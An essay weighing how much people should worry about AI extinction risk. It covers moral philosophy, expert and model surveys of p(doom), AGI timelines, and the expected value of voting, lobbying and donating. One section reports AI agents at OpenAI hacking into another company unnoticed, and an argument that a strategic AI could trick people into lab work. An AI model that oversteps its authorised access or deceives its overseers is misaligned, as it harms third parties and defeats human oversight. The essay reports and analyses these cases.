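In *Moral Saints* (1982), the American philosopher Susan Wolf imagines people whose every action is as morally good as possible, and says she is glad not to be one. One kind of saint is happy only when others are happy, while another has ordinary desires but ignores them out of duty. Neither has time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve a backhand. Wolf thinks a good life can do without any one of these interests, but that a life with no such interests would be oddly empty. She suspects that a saint who gives up a fishing trip without regret never really loved fishing.

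Greenberg advises people to rest as an Olympic athlete does, because a rested athlete is more likely to win. Wolf's essay exposes a gap in this advice. She considers a utilitarian who allows herself a measured amount of a hobby because it makes her more useful, and who would drop it once it no longer did. Wolf thinks this is a weak and peculiar way to love anything. Someone who plays the cello only to be fresh for AI policy work the next day misses most of what cellists get from playing.

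Wolf argues that moral goodness is only part of what makes a life good, so that "a person may be perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral". She grants that the extra happiness well-rounded people create is tiny compared with what they could do for the sick and the starving. Robert Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replied that real saints have rarely been dull, and that they have joys nobody else knows. He may well be right that some people would flourish in a life devoted to preventing catastrophe, but Wolf's point still stands for people who wouldn't.

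Wolf's only answer to how much a person should do when everyone is in danger is that it isn't "as much as possible", and she doubts that any theory could supply a rule. Philosophy Talk's *Saints, Heroes, and Well-Lived Lives* agrees with her in general but criticizes a man who lets someone die, when he could easily save them, because he is enjoying the best meal of his life. The same criticism would apply to anyone who had an easy and reliable way to make extinction less likely and didn't use it.

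### Scheffler's multiplier

Samuel Scheffler, another American philosopher, tried to say more exactly how much a person may hold back. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) he proposed that people may count their own interests for more than anyone else's, up to some multiple, M. If helping would cost you C and would benefit other people by B, you may decline as long as:

M × C ≥ B

Under Singer's strong principle, M is 1. Scheffler didn't say what it should be, and the answer matters. Suppose a career in AI safety would give you one chance in 100 million of preventing extinction, which is worth 80 lives in expectation. Suppose also that giving up the work and the town you love would be as bad for you as losing five of your remaining fifty years, or a tenth of a life. You may then decline only if M is at least 800. But a multiple that large would also let you leave 80 people to drown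 if saving them would shorten your life by five years, which most of us would find shocking. If your chance of preventing extinction were one in 10 billion, a multiple of 8 would be enough. So whether you may decline depends heavily on how much difference you can make.

The permission to put ordinary life first seems to hold even when your own family is in danger, although their lives are among the interests you may favour. If the four members of a family each have fifty years left, a one-in-100-million chance of saving them all is worth about a minute of life in total. A mother who cared only about her family would therefore do better to spend her time with them than to work on reducing the danger. Even if she counts each of them as a thousand strangers, they add only 4,000 to a total of 8 billion. She may act for her children's sake, but nearly all the good she can expect to do is for people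 she will never meet.

Wolf would object to the whole calculation. She thinks it is misleading even to say that people are permitted to live less than morally perfect lives, because that suggests they need permission.

### What Lewis was arguing against

Some people worried about AI have found help in *On Living in an Atomic Age*, an essay by the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis (1948). Lewis tells his readers to live as they would have lived when plague came to London almost every year, or when Vikings might land on any night. He says they were all certain to die even before the atomic bomb was invented, and scientists have only added one more way for it to happen. If the bomb does come, he wants people to be teaching, bathing the children or playing darts, not huddled together "like frightened sheep".

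Someone who reposted the essay for readers worried about AI singled out its first three paragraphs, which contain this advice. In the fourth, Lewis raises the objection that the bomb might destroy civilisation as well as individuals. He answers that civilisation will end anyway, because the universe is running down and nature is "a sinking ship". He admits that people on such a ship would still care if they heard that the boiler might blow up now, but says they would be less desperate than passengers who had thought they were going to arrive somewhere.

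The weakest part of Lewis's essay is the opening, where he comes close to arguing against worry itself. People have no reason to be calm about dying this year just because everyone dies eventually. One reader of the repost objected that it matters a great deal whether humanity dies out thousands or millions of times sooner than it otherwise would.

C. S. Lewis doesn't argue against trying to prevent a nuclear war. People who lived in what he calls "an age of motor accidents" still tried to reduce the danger by fitting seat belts. But he thinks humanity's survival is worth having only if people achieve it by honourable and merciful means. That would count against burning down an AI laboratory, but not against writing to a member of parliament.

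Lewis is most convincing if we read him as arguing only against letting fear take over. Bombs may break our bodies, he writes, but they "need not dominate our minds". A person could follow this advice and still give two evenings a week to a campaign, as long as she could think about something else on the other five. Lewis's reason for not putting survival first was partly religious, since he believed that people come from another world and are strangers in this one. The person who reposted the essay doesn't share that belief, and other readers who don't will get less comfort from it.

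### Slowness at the end of the world

Sarah, who writes the newsletter *Longer Ramblings*, quotes Lewis to support her argument in *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*. She describes living in two worlds since she learned about AI: a Fast World with only a few years left, and a Slow World where there is always more time. She thinks people trying to reduce the danger should work in the Fast World but not live there.

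When a friend gets engaged, Sarah wants to look forward with them to decades of marriage, because that is what being happy for them means. She also worries about becoming contemptuous. To someone who expects everything to change within two years, teenagers on their way to school can start to look like swimmers who haven't seen the tsunami behind them. Sarah doesn't want to pity people like that, especially since they may turn out to be right. She also simply likes the Slow World, including three cups of coffee in bed on a Sunday morning.

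She admits this is a form of denial and says she wants to delude herself as thoroughly as she can. She probably doesn't need to. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely. Even people much more pessimistic than that can share a friend's happiness honestly. Guests at a wedding in 1940 could give the day their attention and be delighted for the couple without believing the groom was sure to survive the war. Deluding yourself is also risky when you have to decide about a pension or a baby, since you would be relying on a forecast you don't believe.

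### Whether ordinary life offers any shelter

Thirty years after proposing his permission, Scheffler made an argument, in the lectures at the centre of *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), that is a problem for anyone who hopes to ignore the end of the world by concentrating on ordinary things. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean only that other people go on living after you die.

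Scheffler asks you to suppose that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks few people would be indifferent, even though the asteroid wouldn't shorten their own lives, and that many would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher might see little reason to carry on, since a cure may be decades away and even an immediate one would help patients only for a short time. People who build bridges or reform institutions might feel the same. He also thinks fewer people would want children. He is less sure that novelists and historians would lose interest in their work.

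The asteroid is horrifying partly because it would kill your friends and family early. To remove this factor, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which people can no longer have babies. Nobody has to die young, but humanity is coming to an end. He finds it plausible that apathy and despair would still spread. Yet everyone now alive will die fairly soon anyway, and people don't treat that as an emergency. He concludes that in one respect the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because we need to expect that they will exist to keep finding our activities worthwhile.

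If Scheffler is right, people who put ordinary life first have their own reason to care about extinction, whatever they think of Singer. Marta teaches chemistry to fourteen-year-olds partly because they will be adults one day. Pretending that all is well wouldn't restore the point of her lessons. Scheffler imagines a drug that makes people believe, falsely, that humanity will continue, and he thinks we wouldn't accept it as a real solution. The same objection applies to the self-deception Sarah recommends.

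Scheffler admits that he is guessing how people would react. They might despair only because they had grown up expecting humanity to continue, or because nobody would be left to look after them in old age. He replies, again guessing, that people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence from the start, and that having robot carers would not make people much less unhappy.

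He also concedes that some things would keep their value, including relief from pain and probably friendship. Harry Frankfurt, a philosopher who commented on the lectures, thought the list was much longer. The swimmer's Saturdays probably belong on it, because a girl who loves racing doesn't race for the sake of future generations.

A harder problem is that humanity will die out eventually, as Lewis said, and hardly anyone minds. In the film *Annie Hall*, a boy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. We laugh at him, but if an ending in billions of years doesn't make homework less worthwhile, it isn't clear why an ending next century should. Scheffler suggests that we can't really grasp such lengths of time, and he isn't sure we have a reason to treat the two cases differently. It also can't be true that every activity is worthwhile only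 if there will be people afterwards. If it were, the last generation's activities would be worthless, which would undermine those of the generation before, and so on back to ours. Some things have to be worth doing for their own sake, or there would be little reason to want people to go on doing them.

The asteroid is also certain to arrive, whereas most people who fear AI think it will probably not kill everyone. If the risk of extinction is 10%, there is still a 90% chance that the cancer researcher will have patients to cure. The thought experiment is more troubling for someone who shares Yudkowsky's expectations than for someone who shares Hubinger's.

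Scheffler says his argument mainly shows how much we depend on future people, not how strongly we are moved to help them. Depending on something doesn't always oblige you to think about it. Families depend on clean water every day, but few think about the waterworks. They should still pay the bill and vote against a council that neglects the pipes. If engineers put the chance of the supply failing permanently at one in ten, and too few people were working on repairs, a family would have reason to do much more. Missing a few swimming competitions to help would then be consistent with putting the family first.

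## How likely and how soon, and what doubt should do

The waterworks family's engineers agreed on a figure, but experts on AI disagree by a factor of a hundred or more. Intense concern is easiest to defend if catastrophe is both likely and near, and critics of high-stakes framing usually deny both. People who act calmly or put ordinary life first can accept almost any probability of catastrophe, but how much they ought to do still depends on that probability.

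### The researchers' 10%

The most widely quoted estimate comes from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the latest in a series of surveys that Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, has run since 2016. AI Impacts published it in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before any of the incidents that made the subject famous. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

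AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. The commentator Richard Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

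People who repeat the result often leave out that the question has no deadline and covers futures in which everyone survives but machines are in charge. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The researchers may have meant mostly extinction or mostly disempowerment, and their answers don't show which.

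A low response rate matters if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If such people were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share, x, would satisfy:

3x / (3x + 1 − x) = 0.51

That makes x about 26%. A commenter on a post about an earlier AI Impacts survey thought a bias that large was implausible, because the invitation had described the survey as being about progress in AI, not danger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* checked the 2023 round and found that most groups had replied at similar rates. Small changes in wording still moved the share giving at least 10% from 38% to 51%, so the difference between 8% and 12% means little.

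Few of these researchers seem to treat extinction as their main worry. According to Portfolio, 83% of them had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern in answer to an open-ended question. So it is common for people who know the technology to put the danger at 10% and be far from intensely concerned. Their level of concern may be right, or their feelings may lag behind their beliefs, as Carlsmith's did.

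### The same question, put to 241 language models

On 6 November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, word for word. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

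The models' agreement does little to confirm their answers, because the models learned to write from overlapping collections of human text, which probably include the published surveys. Kauk found that 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts, forecasters or the like. Developers also train models to give moderate, acceptable answers on contentious subjects.

A standard formula shows how little the number 241 is worth. If n sources have errors that correlate with one another at a rate r, they carry as much information as this many independent sources:

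n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, 241 models would count as about two independent ones, and their output would still largely repeat what people had written.

One of Kauk's results is harder to explain as repetition of published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk considers whether the answers of more capable models reflect their own abilities more accurately, but says the data don't show this. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, which counts somewhat against the idea. A stronger test would be to train a model without any published estimates and see what estimate it gives. Until someone does that, a chatbot's p(doom) should carry almost no weight with a worried person beyond that of the surveys it probably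 came from.

### Other groups and other questions

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that specialists in an earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century near 3%. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, put it at roughly a tenth of that.

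The audience of a public event at Harvard University was at the other extreme. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was around 50% before the event began. The question was almost identical to the AI Impacts one, but added the word "unimpeded" to the description of AI's progress. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried than most.

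Some individual insiders give even higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance of everyone dying because of superintelligence at about 50%, mostly through actions taken in "the next few to 10 years" (quoted in Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*). A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) attributes a figure of 70% within three years to Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

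Company leaders have been vaguer. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, but he didn't say what that would involve or by when. After Coxon's resignation, he declined to give CNN a figure. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, said in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. "Meaningful" could cover anything from 1% to 40%.

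*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also gives a figure of 10%, but with a much milder definition of disaster. Its panel of 272 experts revised their estimates over several rounds after seeing one another's reasoning, and judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. According to IDM, more than $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that.

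| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10% |
| Harvard audience | Much the same | No date | Median about 50% |
| Specialists in the forecasting tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Near 3% |
| Panel of 272 experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
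| Hubinger | Extinction | 2036 | Over 10% |
| Irving | Everyone dying | No date, mostly through actions within ten years | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | 2029 | 70% without regulation or a slowdown |

Hubinger and the median researcher both gave estimates of roughly 10%, but Hubinger's is far more alarming because it covers only ten years and counts only extinction.

### How soon

In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion here means a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects this and similar statements but reports that most people in AI safety still expect the extreme dangers to be a few years away rather than a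 few months.

The new evidence behind these statements comes mainly from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded on 5 November that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because the models were helping. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. But Anthropic removed the most important data from the public report, saying it would help competitors, so outsiders have to take the central claim largely on trust. Cotra asked for much more and better evidence.

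Forecasters outside the laboratories expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

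The condition matters. If one person held all of those median views, their chance of AGI by 2039 would be:

0.8 × 25% = 20%

It would be lower still for 2036. Such a person could reach Hubinger's 10% only by thinking that AGI was more likely than not to kill everyone, and to do so almost at once. Someone who thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2033 needs only about a one-in-nine chance that it proves fatal within three years. Two people can therefore disagree enormously about extinction by 2036 while holding similar views about how dangerous AGI would be. (An AI might also become dangerous before it met the panel's definition, which would raise the first person's figure.)

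Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In an October 2026 online poll of 103 AI researchers that used a looser definition, 22% said that AGI already existed, while 52% thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. So two people whose dates for AGI are decades apart may mean different things by the term.

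A more useful forecast for deciding how much to care is the same panel's 35% chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society will be at least comparable to agriculture's. The institute's experts gave another 35% to an effect more like electricity's. On these figures, the slow camp still thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of transformative AI within fourteen years.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

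AI Impacts has repeatedly asked when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a related survey, gives the figure for 2019.

| Answers from | Even chance by | Years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

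The surveys' forecast date barely moved for six years, then came 17 years closer in two rounds after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Carlsmith's rule about predictable changes of mind applies here too. Researchers who expect the next survey to give an earlier date again, and can't say why a later one is just as likely, should already have moved their own forecasts earlier.

These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded, though. In 2024, AI Impacts asked the same population when every occupation could be automated, and the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. It is hard to see how machines could do every task better and more cheaply while most jobs remained impossible to automate for another half-century, so the researchers evidently don't have one settled forecast.

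On narrower questions, the recent errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long it takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already most of the increase the experts had predicted for the end of the year.

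That is a good reason to distrust slow forecasts of what AI can do on tests. It is weaker evidence about when AI will take over whole occupations, and almost no evidence about whether AI will kill anyone. According to Jimmys Post's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, Grace and her colleagues showed that researchers in 2016 had done a "fairly good job" of predicting AI milestones, while the philosopher Émile Torres thinks many AI experts have a poor record. Even if Grace is right, predicting when a program will write a passable pop song gives researchers little practice at predicting extinction. The fast camp's main claim also can't be checked until 2027.

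### What the incidents of 2026 are evidence of

The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that during the summer about 700 AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves) inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. The researchers running the test didn't know, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek reprint of a Bloomberg article. Such incidents show that AI agents can coordinate and can pursue a goal by means their operators never authorised, and that a leading company can fail to notice in time. People worried about AI risk had long predicted roughly this behaviour, but ten years ago nobody could point to an example.

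However, the agents weren't trying to hurt anyone, and people did stop them. Breaking into a computer is also far easier than killing 8 billion people. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, explains that making a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and that one mistake ruins it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that a much more strategic AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Xing's point is a good reason to doubt that today's systems could do it. Larsen's reply depends on systems that don't exist yet, so we can't judge from these incidents whether he is right.

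How far the incidents should move anyone depends on how much more likely they were if AI is headed for catastrophe than if it isn't. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the rule for updating them is:

new odds = old odds × (how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real)

Suppose two people think the incidents were twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If one started at 2%, they should move to about 4%, and if the other started at 20%, they should move to about 33%. Both have responded correctly, though they are now further apart in percentage points. Someone who expected careless companies to have accidents like this either way would use a ratio close to 1 instead of 2, and hardly move. So it is unfair to accuse people of ignoring the evidence just because they are still calm.

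### Averaging the experts

A layperson who can't settle these arguments might average the experts' estimates. Suppose five experts say 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 90%. The mean is 25% and the median is 10%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, the fifth root of the five odds multiplied together, which converts back to a probability of 7%.

If you think each of the five experts is equally likely to have the right figure, you should use the mean, because your chance of catastrophe is then the average of theirs. But the expert who said 90% supplies 71% of the total, so the mean depends heavily on whether that person deserves equal weight. The geometric mean of the odds is too sensitive to very low estimates instead. If the least worried expert says 0.0001% rather than 0.1%, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of the odds falls from 7% to 2%. It seems odd that one person's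 extreme confidence should lower the estimate so much.

Which experts you choose matters even more than which average you use. The Harvard audience would give you about 50%, and the tournament's superforecasters well under 1%. The experts are also not independent of one another. Mother Jones points out that the people most worried about AI belong to a small world, and that Cotra and Christiano, two of the worried people it quotes, are married. Their views partly come from the same sources, so they are weaker evidence than the number of people holding them suggests.

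### Picking the best-informed

Hanania observes that a non-expert can usually trust a consensus of experts, but this field has no consensus. It is also hard to tell which group knows most, because several have a claim and each has an obvious weakness.

Researchers at the leading companies see systems before anyone else. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found those at the companies less sceptical of explosive growth than those at universities. The company researchers may know something the others don't, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join a company that is trying to produce it. Ordinary AI researchers are more numerous and less self-selected, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, found that many of them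 had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Safety researchers know those ideas well, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters have the best general record, but they earned it on questions that resolved within a few years, and they too underestimated how fast AI would improve in the spring of 2026.

It is better to ask each group about the part it knows. People inside the companies know best what current models do, and their claims are more credible when outsiders such as METR can check them. Biologists know how hard it is to make and spread a pathogen. Forecasters are useful for spotting when a scenario requires several things to go wrong in a row. No group has shown that it can combine all this knowledge into a reliable probability of extinction. Still, a lay person who settles on 0.01% or 95% would have to be confident that most of the people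 who study AI are badly wrong, and very few lay people have grounds for that.

The Bloomberg article's first answer to whether AI will kill us all is "Nobody knows". That is true, but it doesn't justify calm. People who don't know whether a mushroom is poisonous don't eat it. The article's second answer is that AI probably won't kill us all, although the odds are worryingly high, which is about as much as the experts' estimates support.

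### Acting at 2% and at 20%

People can often decide what to do without deciding whose estimate to believe. A commenter on Hanania's article claims that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, since in either case people should try to make the risk far smaller. This is often true, and we can work out when with simple arithmetic.

Tom puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 2%, and his brother Adam puts it at 20%. Their government proposes compulsory inspections of the most powerful AI systems, which both brothers think would remove a thousandth of whatever risk there is. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, Tom expects the inspections to save 160,000 lives and Adam expects them to save 1.6 million. Suppose the inspections would also delay some new medicines, and people would die waiting for them. The brothers should support the plan if their probability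 is above:

deaths from the delay / (0.001 × 8 billion)

| Deaths from the delay | Support if the risk is above | Tom, at 2% | Adam, at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | Supports | Supports |
| 500,000 | 6% | Opposes | Supports |
| 2 million | 25% | Opposes | Opposes |

The brothers need to settle their argument about p(doom) only in the middle case, because they already agree on what to do if the delay would cause either 50,000 or 2 million deaths. Even in the middle case, it might be more useful to discuss the inspections. If Tom became convinced that inspections would remove a hundredth of the risk, he would expect them to save as many lives as Adam does, and would support the plan without raising his 2% estimate.

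The same reasoning applies to smaller choices. Both brothers have reason to read one careful account of the danger, ask a candidate where she stands on inspections, and keep sleeping eight hours a night. But Adam might have reason to give up something large that Tom should keep. This method only shows which disagreements about probabilities are worth having. Probabilities still matter, because a superforecaster who put the risk at 0.3% would oppose all three versions of the plan.

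Waiting for the experts to agree doesn't help either. Irving doesn't expect his own estimate to fall below 10% or rise above 90% before the danger has either passed or arrived. If he is right, someone who waits for certainty will wait until it no longer matters. Doubt should make people readier to revise their estimates. Tom and Adam could each write down now what would change their figures. Tom might name an AI system that kept evading control for weeks after its operators had found it, and Adam might name two years in which outside inspectors had full access and found nothing of the kind.

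## Whether one person's concern can change anything

Tom and Adam had a proposal that both thought would remove some of the risk. Most people who worry about AI have no such proposal. One content writer first feared that ChatGPT would take her job, then looked for information and found Hinton's warnings and later Yudkowsky's. She began spending every free second searching the internet for timelines and p(doom)s, which she compared to getting diagnoses from about thirty doctors. Her technical background was school mathematics and some HTML she had taught herself at 15, and when she asked an effective-altruist forum how other people coped, she said she was paralysed by the thought that she couldn't do anything.

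Only some of her worry could lead to action. If her representative hasn't decided how to vote on an AI bill, she can try to influence the vote this week. She can't change whether artificial general intelligence arrives in 2029 or 2034, and another forecast won't help her unless she would live differently in the two cases. Almost all her searching was about things like this that she couldn't change. But she may have been too quick to conclude that nothing she did could matter. One person who replied to her, who had a master's degree in machine learning, said that a content writer who tried to understand the subject and wrote about it clearly would be doing something valuable.

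### Eighty-two lives

With 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million saves 82 lives in expectation. You would still have a 99.999999% chance of making no difference. So even if the content writer is right that she would almost certainly change nothing, trying could still be worthwhile. This isn't Pascal's mugging, at least at the odds usually discussed. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that if people dismissed every one-in-a-million chance, they would have to give up voting and much ordinary safety work.

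It is hard to tell whether the chance is one in a hundred million, a thousand times higher, or zero. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023) tries to estimate it for a researcher. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so averting one saves roughly 8,000 lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill everyone. The post uses three models, which it calls "extremely naive and simple".

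The linear model assumes that expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by ten percentage points, with each newcomer contributing equally. That gives about 10 microdooms per career. Another model assumes diminishing returns, so that each newcomer adds less than the one before. If 100,000 people could lower the risk by 20 points, one more person joining the first 350 would avert 49 microdooms. A formula that comes very close to this answer is:

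20% × ln(351 / 350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.005%

That formula implies that the first 350 people have already lowered the risk by about ten percentage points, which is the claim a sceptic would doubt. The remaining model assumes the same ten-point reduction directly and attributes 90% of it to the best 10% of researchers. On those assumptions, the median researcher averts 31 microdooms and the mean is 286.

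Every input is open to dispute. The post assumes that the risk is above 20%, but someone who puts it at 2% can't believe that anybody will reduce it by twenty percentage points. If 3,500 people were already working on the problem instead of 350, the model with diminishing returns would give a newcomer about 5 microdooms instead of 49. The average of 286 microdooms is ten percentage points divided by the 350 people already in the field, so the next person to join may add far less. A commenter observed that most papers have little influence, and that someone else would often have made the same discovery a bit later.

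Nobody can run an experiment to settle whether one person's concern changes anything. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* explains that a randomised trial would need several copies of the world, some with the research being evaluated and some without it. The paper suggests measuring intermediate results instead, and reducing any estimate of impact in proportion to the number of people who must help for the work to succeed.

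*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) gives a much lower estimate than the linear model, which credits a single career with saving 82,000 lives. It estimates that an additional early-career researcher is worth a few million dollars a year in donations to highly effective charities, using what its author believes are very conservative inputs. If such charities save a life for $5,000, then $3 million a year would save 600 lives a year, and a researcher would need well over a century to save 82,000. Both estimates are large, but neither is reliable enough to base a career choice on.

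### A voter, a letter-writer and a donor

Most people will never do AI research, but many can vote. A single vote matters only if it decides the election. The philosopher Jason Brennan once estimated the chance of this as so small that the benefit of voting, in dollars, would have more than 2,600 zeros after the decimal point. Barnett, in *Utilitarianism and Voting*, proves with very little mathematics that this estimate is far too low.

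Take an election with N voters and two candidates. Suppose the underdog has at least a 15% chance of winning, but less than a 1% chance of winning by 20 points or more. Then there is at least a 14% chance that the underdog gets between 50% and 60% of the vote. About N/10 different results fall in that range. If they were all equally likely, each would have a probability of:

0.14 / (N/10) = 1.4 / N

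But the forecast has the underdog losing, and results become less likely the further they are from the forecast. A tie is the result in the range closest to the forecast, so it must be the most likely one, with a probability of at least 1.4/N. In *Casting the Decisive Vote*, Ord (2023) similarly concludes that the chance can't be much below one in the number of voters unless the result is nearly certain in advance.

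In a US presidential election, the chance that your vote decides the outcome depends on where you live. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used polls taken before the 2008 election to estimate this chance. It was about 1 in 10 million in four closely contested states, including New Mexico and Virginia, and 1 in 60 million for the average voter. In a safe state like California, it can be effectively zero.

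80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* gives an example in which one candidate would bring a 1 in 500 chance of nuclear war and the other 1 in 1,000. If electing the safer candidate would lower the risk of extinction from AI by the same difference, 1 in 1,000, a vote for them in a close state would save 0.82 lives in expectation, and an average vote would save 0.14. Voting takes perhaps an hour, so this is a very good use of the time. But the voter has to know which candidate is safer. Someone who is 75% sure has a 25% chance of helping the wrong one, which halves the expected benefit, and for someone who is 50% sure the expected benefit is zero.

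An advantage of writing to a legislator is that you can ask for something specific. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole 2014) describes a field experiment in Michigan in which constituents phoned some state legislators about a bill and left others alone. Being in the group that got calls raised a legislator's support by about 12 percentage points. An earlier experiment by Bergan, in New Hampshire, found a 20-point effect from about three emails per legislator. An effect that large is more plausible because each of those legislators represents only about 3,000 people.

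*Writing Your Representatives* uses these results to estimate that changing one outcome takes about 17,000 messages to the Michigan legislature or 2.2 million to the US Congress. If a federal law would lower the risk of extinction by one in a thousand, a single message to Congress would save 3.7 lives in expectation. The essay's 90% interval for Congress runs from 810,000 to 17 million messages, so the expected number of lives saved could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 10.

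It would be surprising if a letter were worth several times as much as a vote in a swing state. It may be worth that much because hardly anyone writes, or the estimate may be wrong. Neither experiment involved Congress, whose members may get about 3,000 messages a week, and each tested only one bill. In Michigan, legislators who got 65 calls seemed if anything to respond less than those who got 22 or 33, though the difference could have been chance. Professional lobbyists haven't always done better, either. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures that found no evidence that lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions.

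The donor's calculation is the least reliable. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021) asks how much effective altruists should be willing to spend to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. The person who asked suggested $100 million to $1 billion, but later called the figures "very not robust". They also derived a price of $20 billion from an interview with Ajeya Cotra, though others thought she had meant it as a very cautious bound. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save 820,000 lives on average, so a $5,000 donation would save 41 lives at the lowest of these prices and 0.2 at the highest, while the same donation to a malaria charity might save one.

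But these amounts are only what people said they would be willing to pay. A donor would also have to know that some organisation can lower the risk for that amount, and nobody has shown this.

| Action | What it assumes | Expected lives saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote in a close US state | 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election; the winner lowers the risk by 0.1 points | 0.82 |
| One average US vote | 1 in 60 million; same effect | 0.14 |
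| One message to Congress | 1 in 2.2 million chance of changing the outcome; the law lowers the risk by 0.1 points | 3.7 |
| $5,000 donation | $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.01 points | 4.1 |
| One research career | 10 microdooms | 82,000 |

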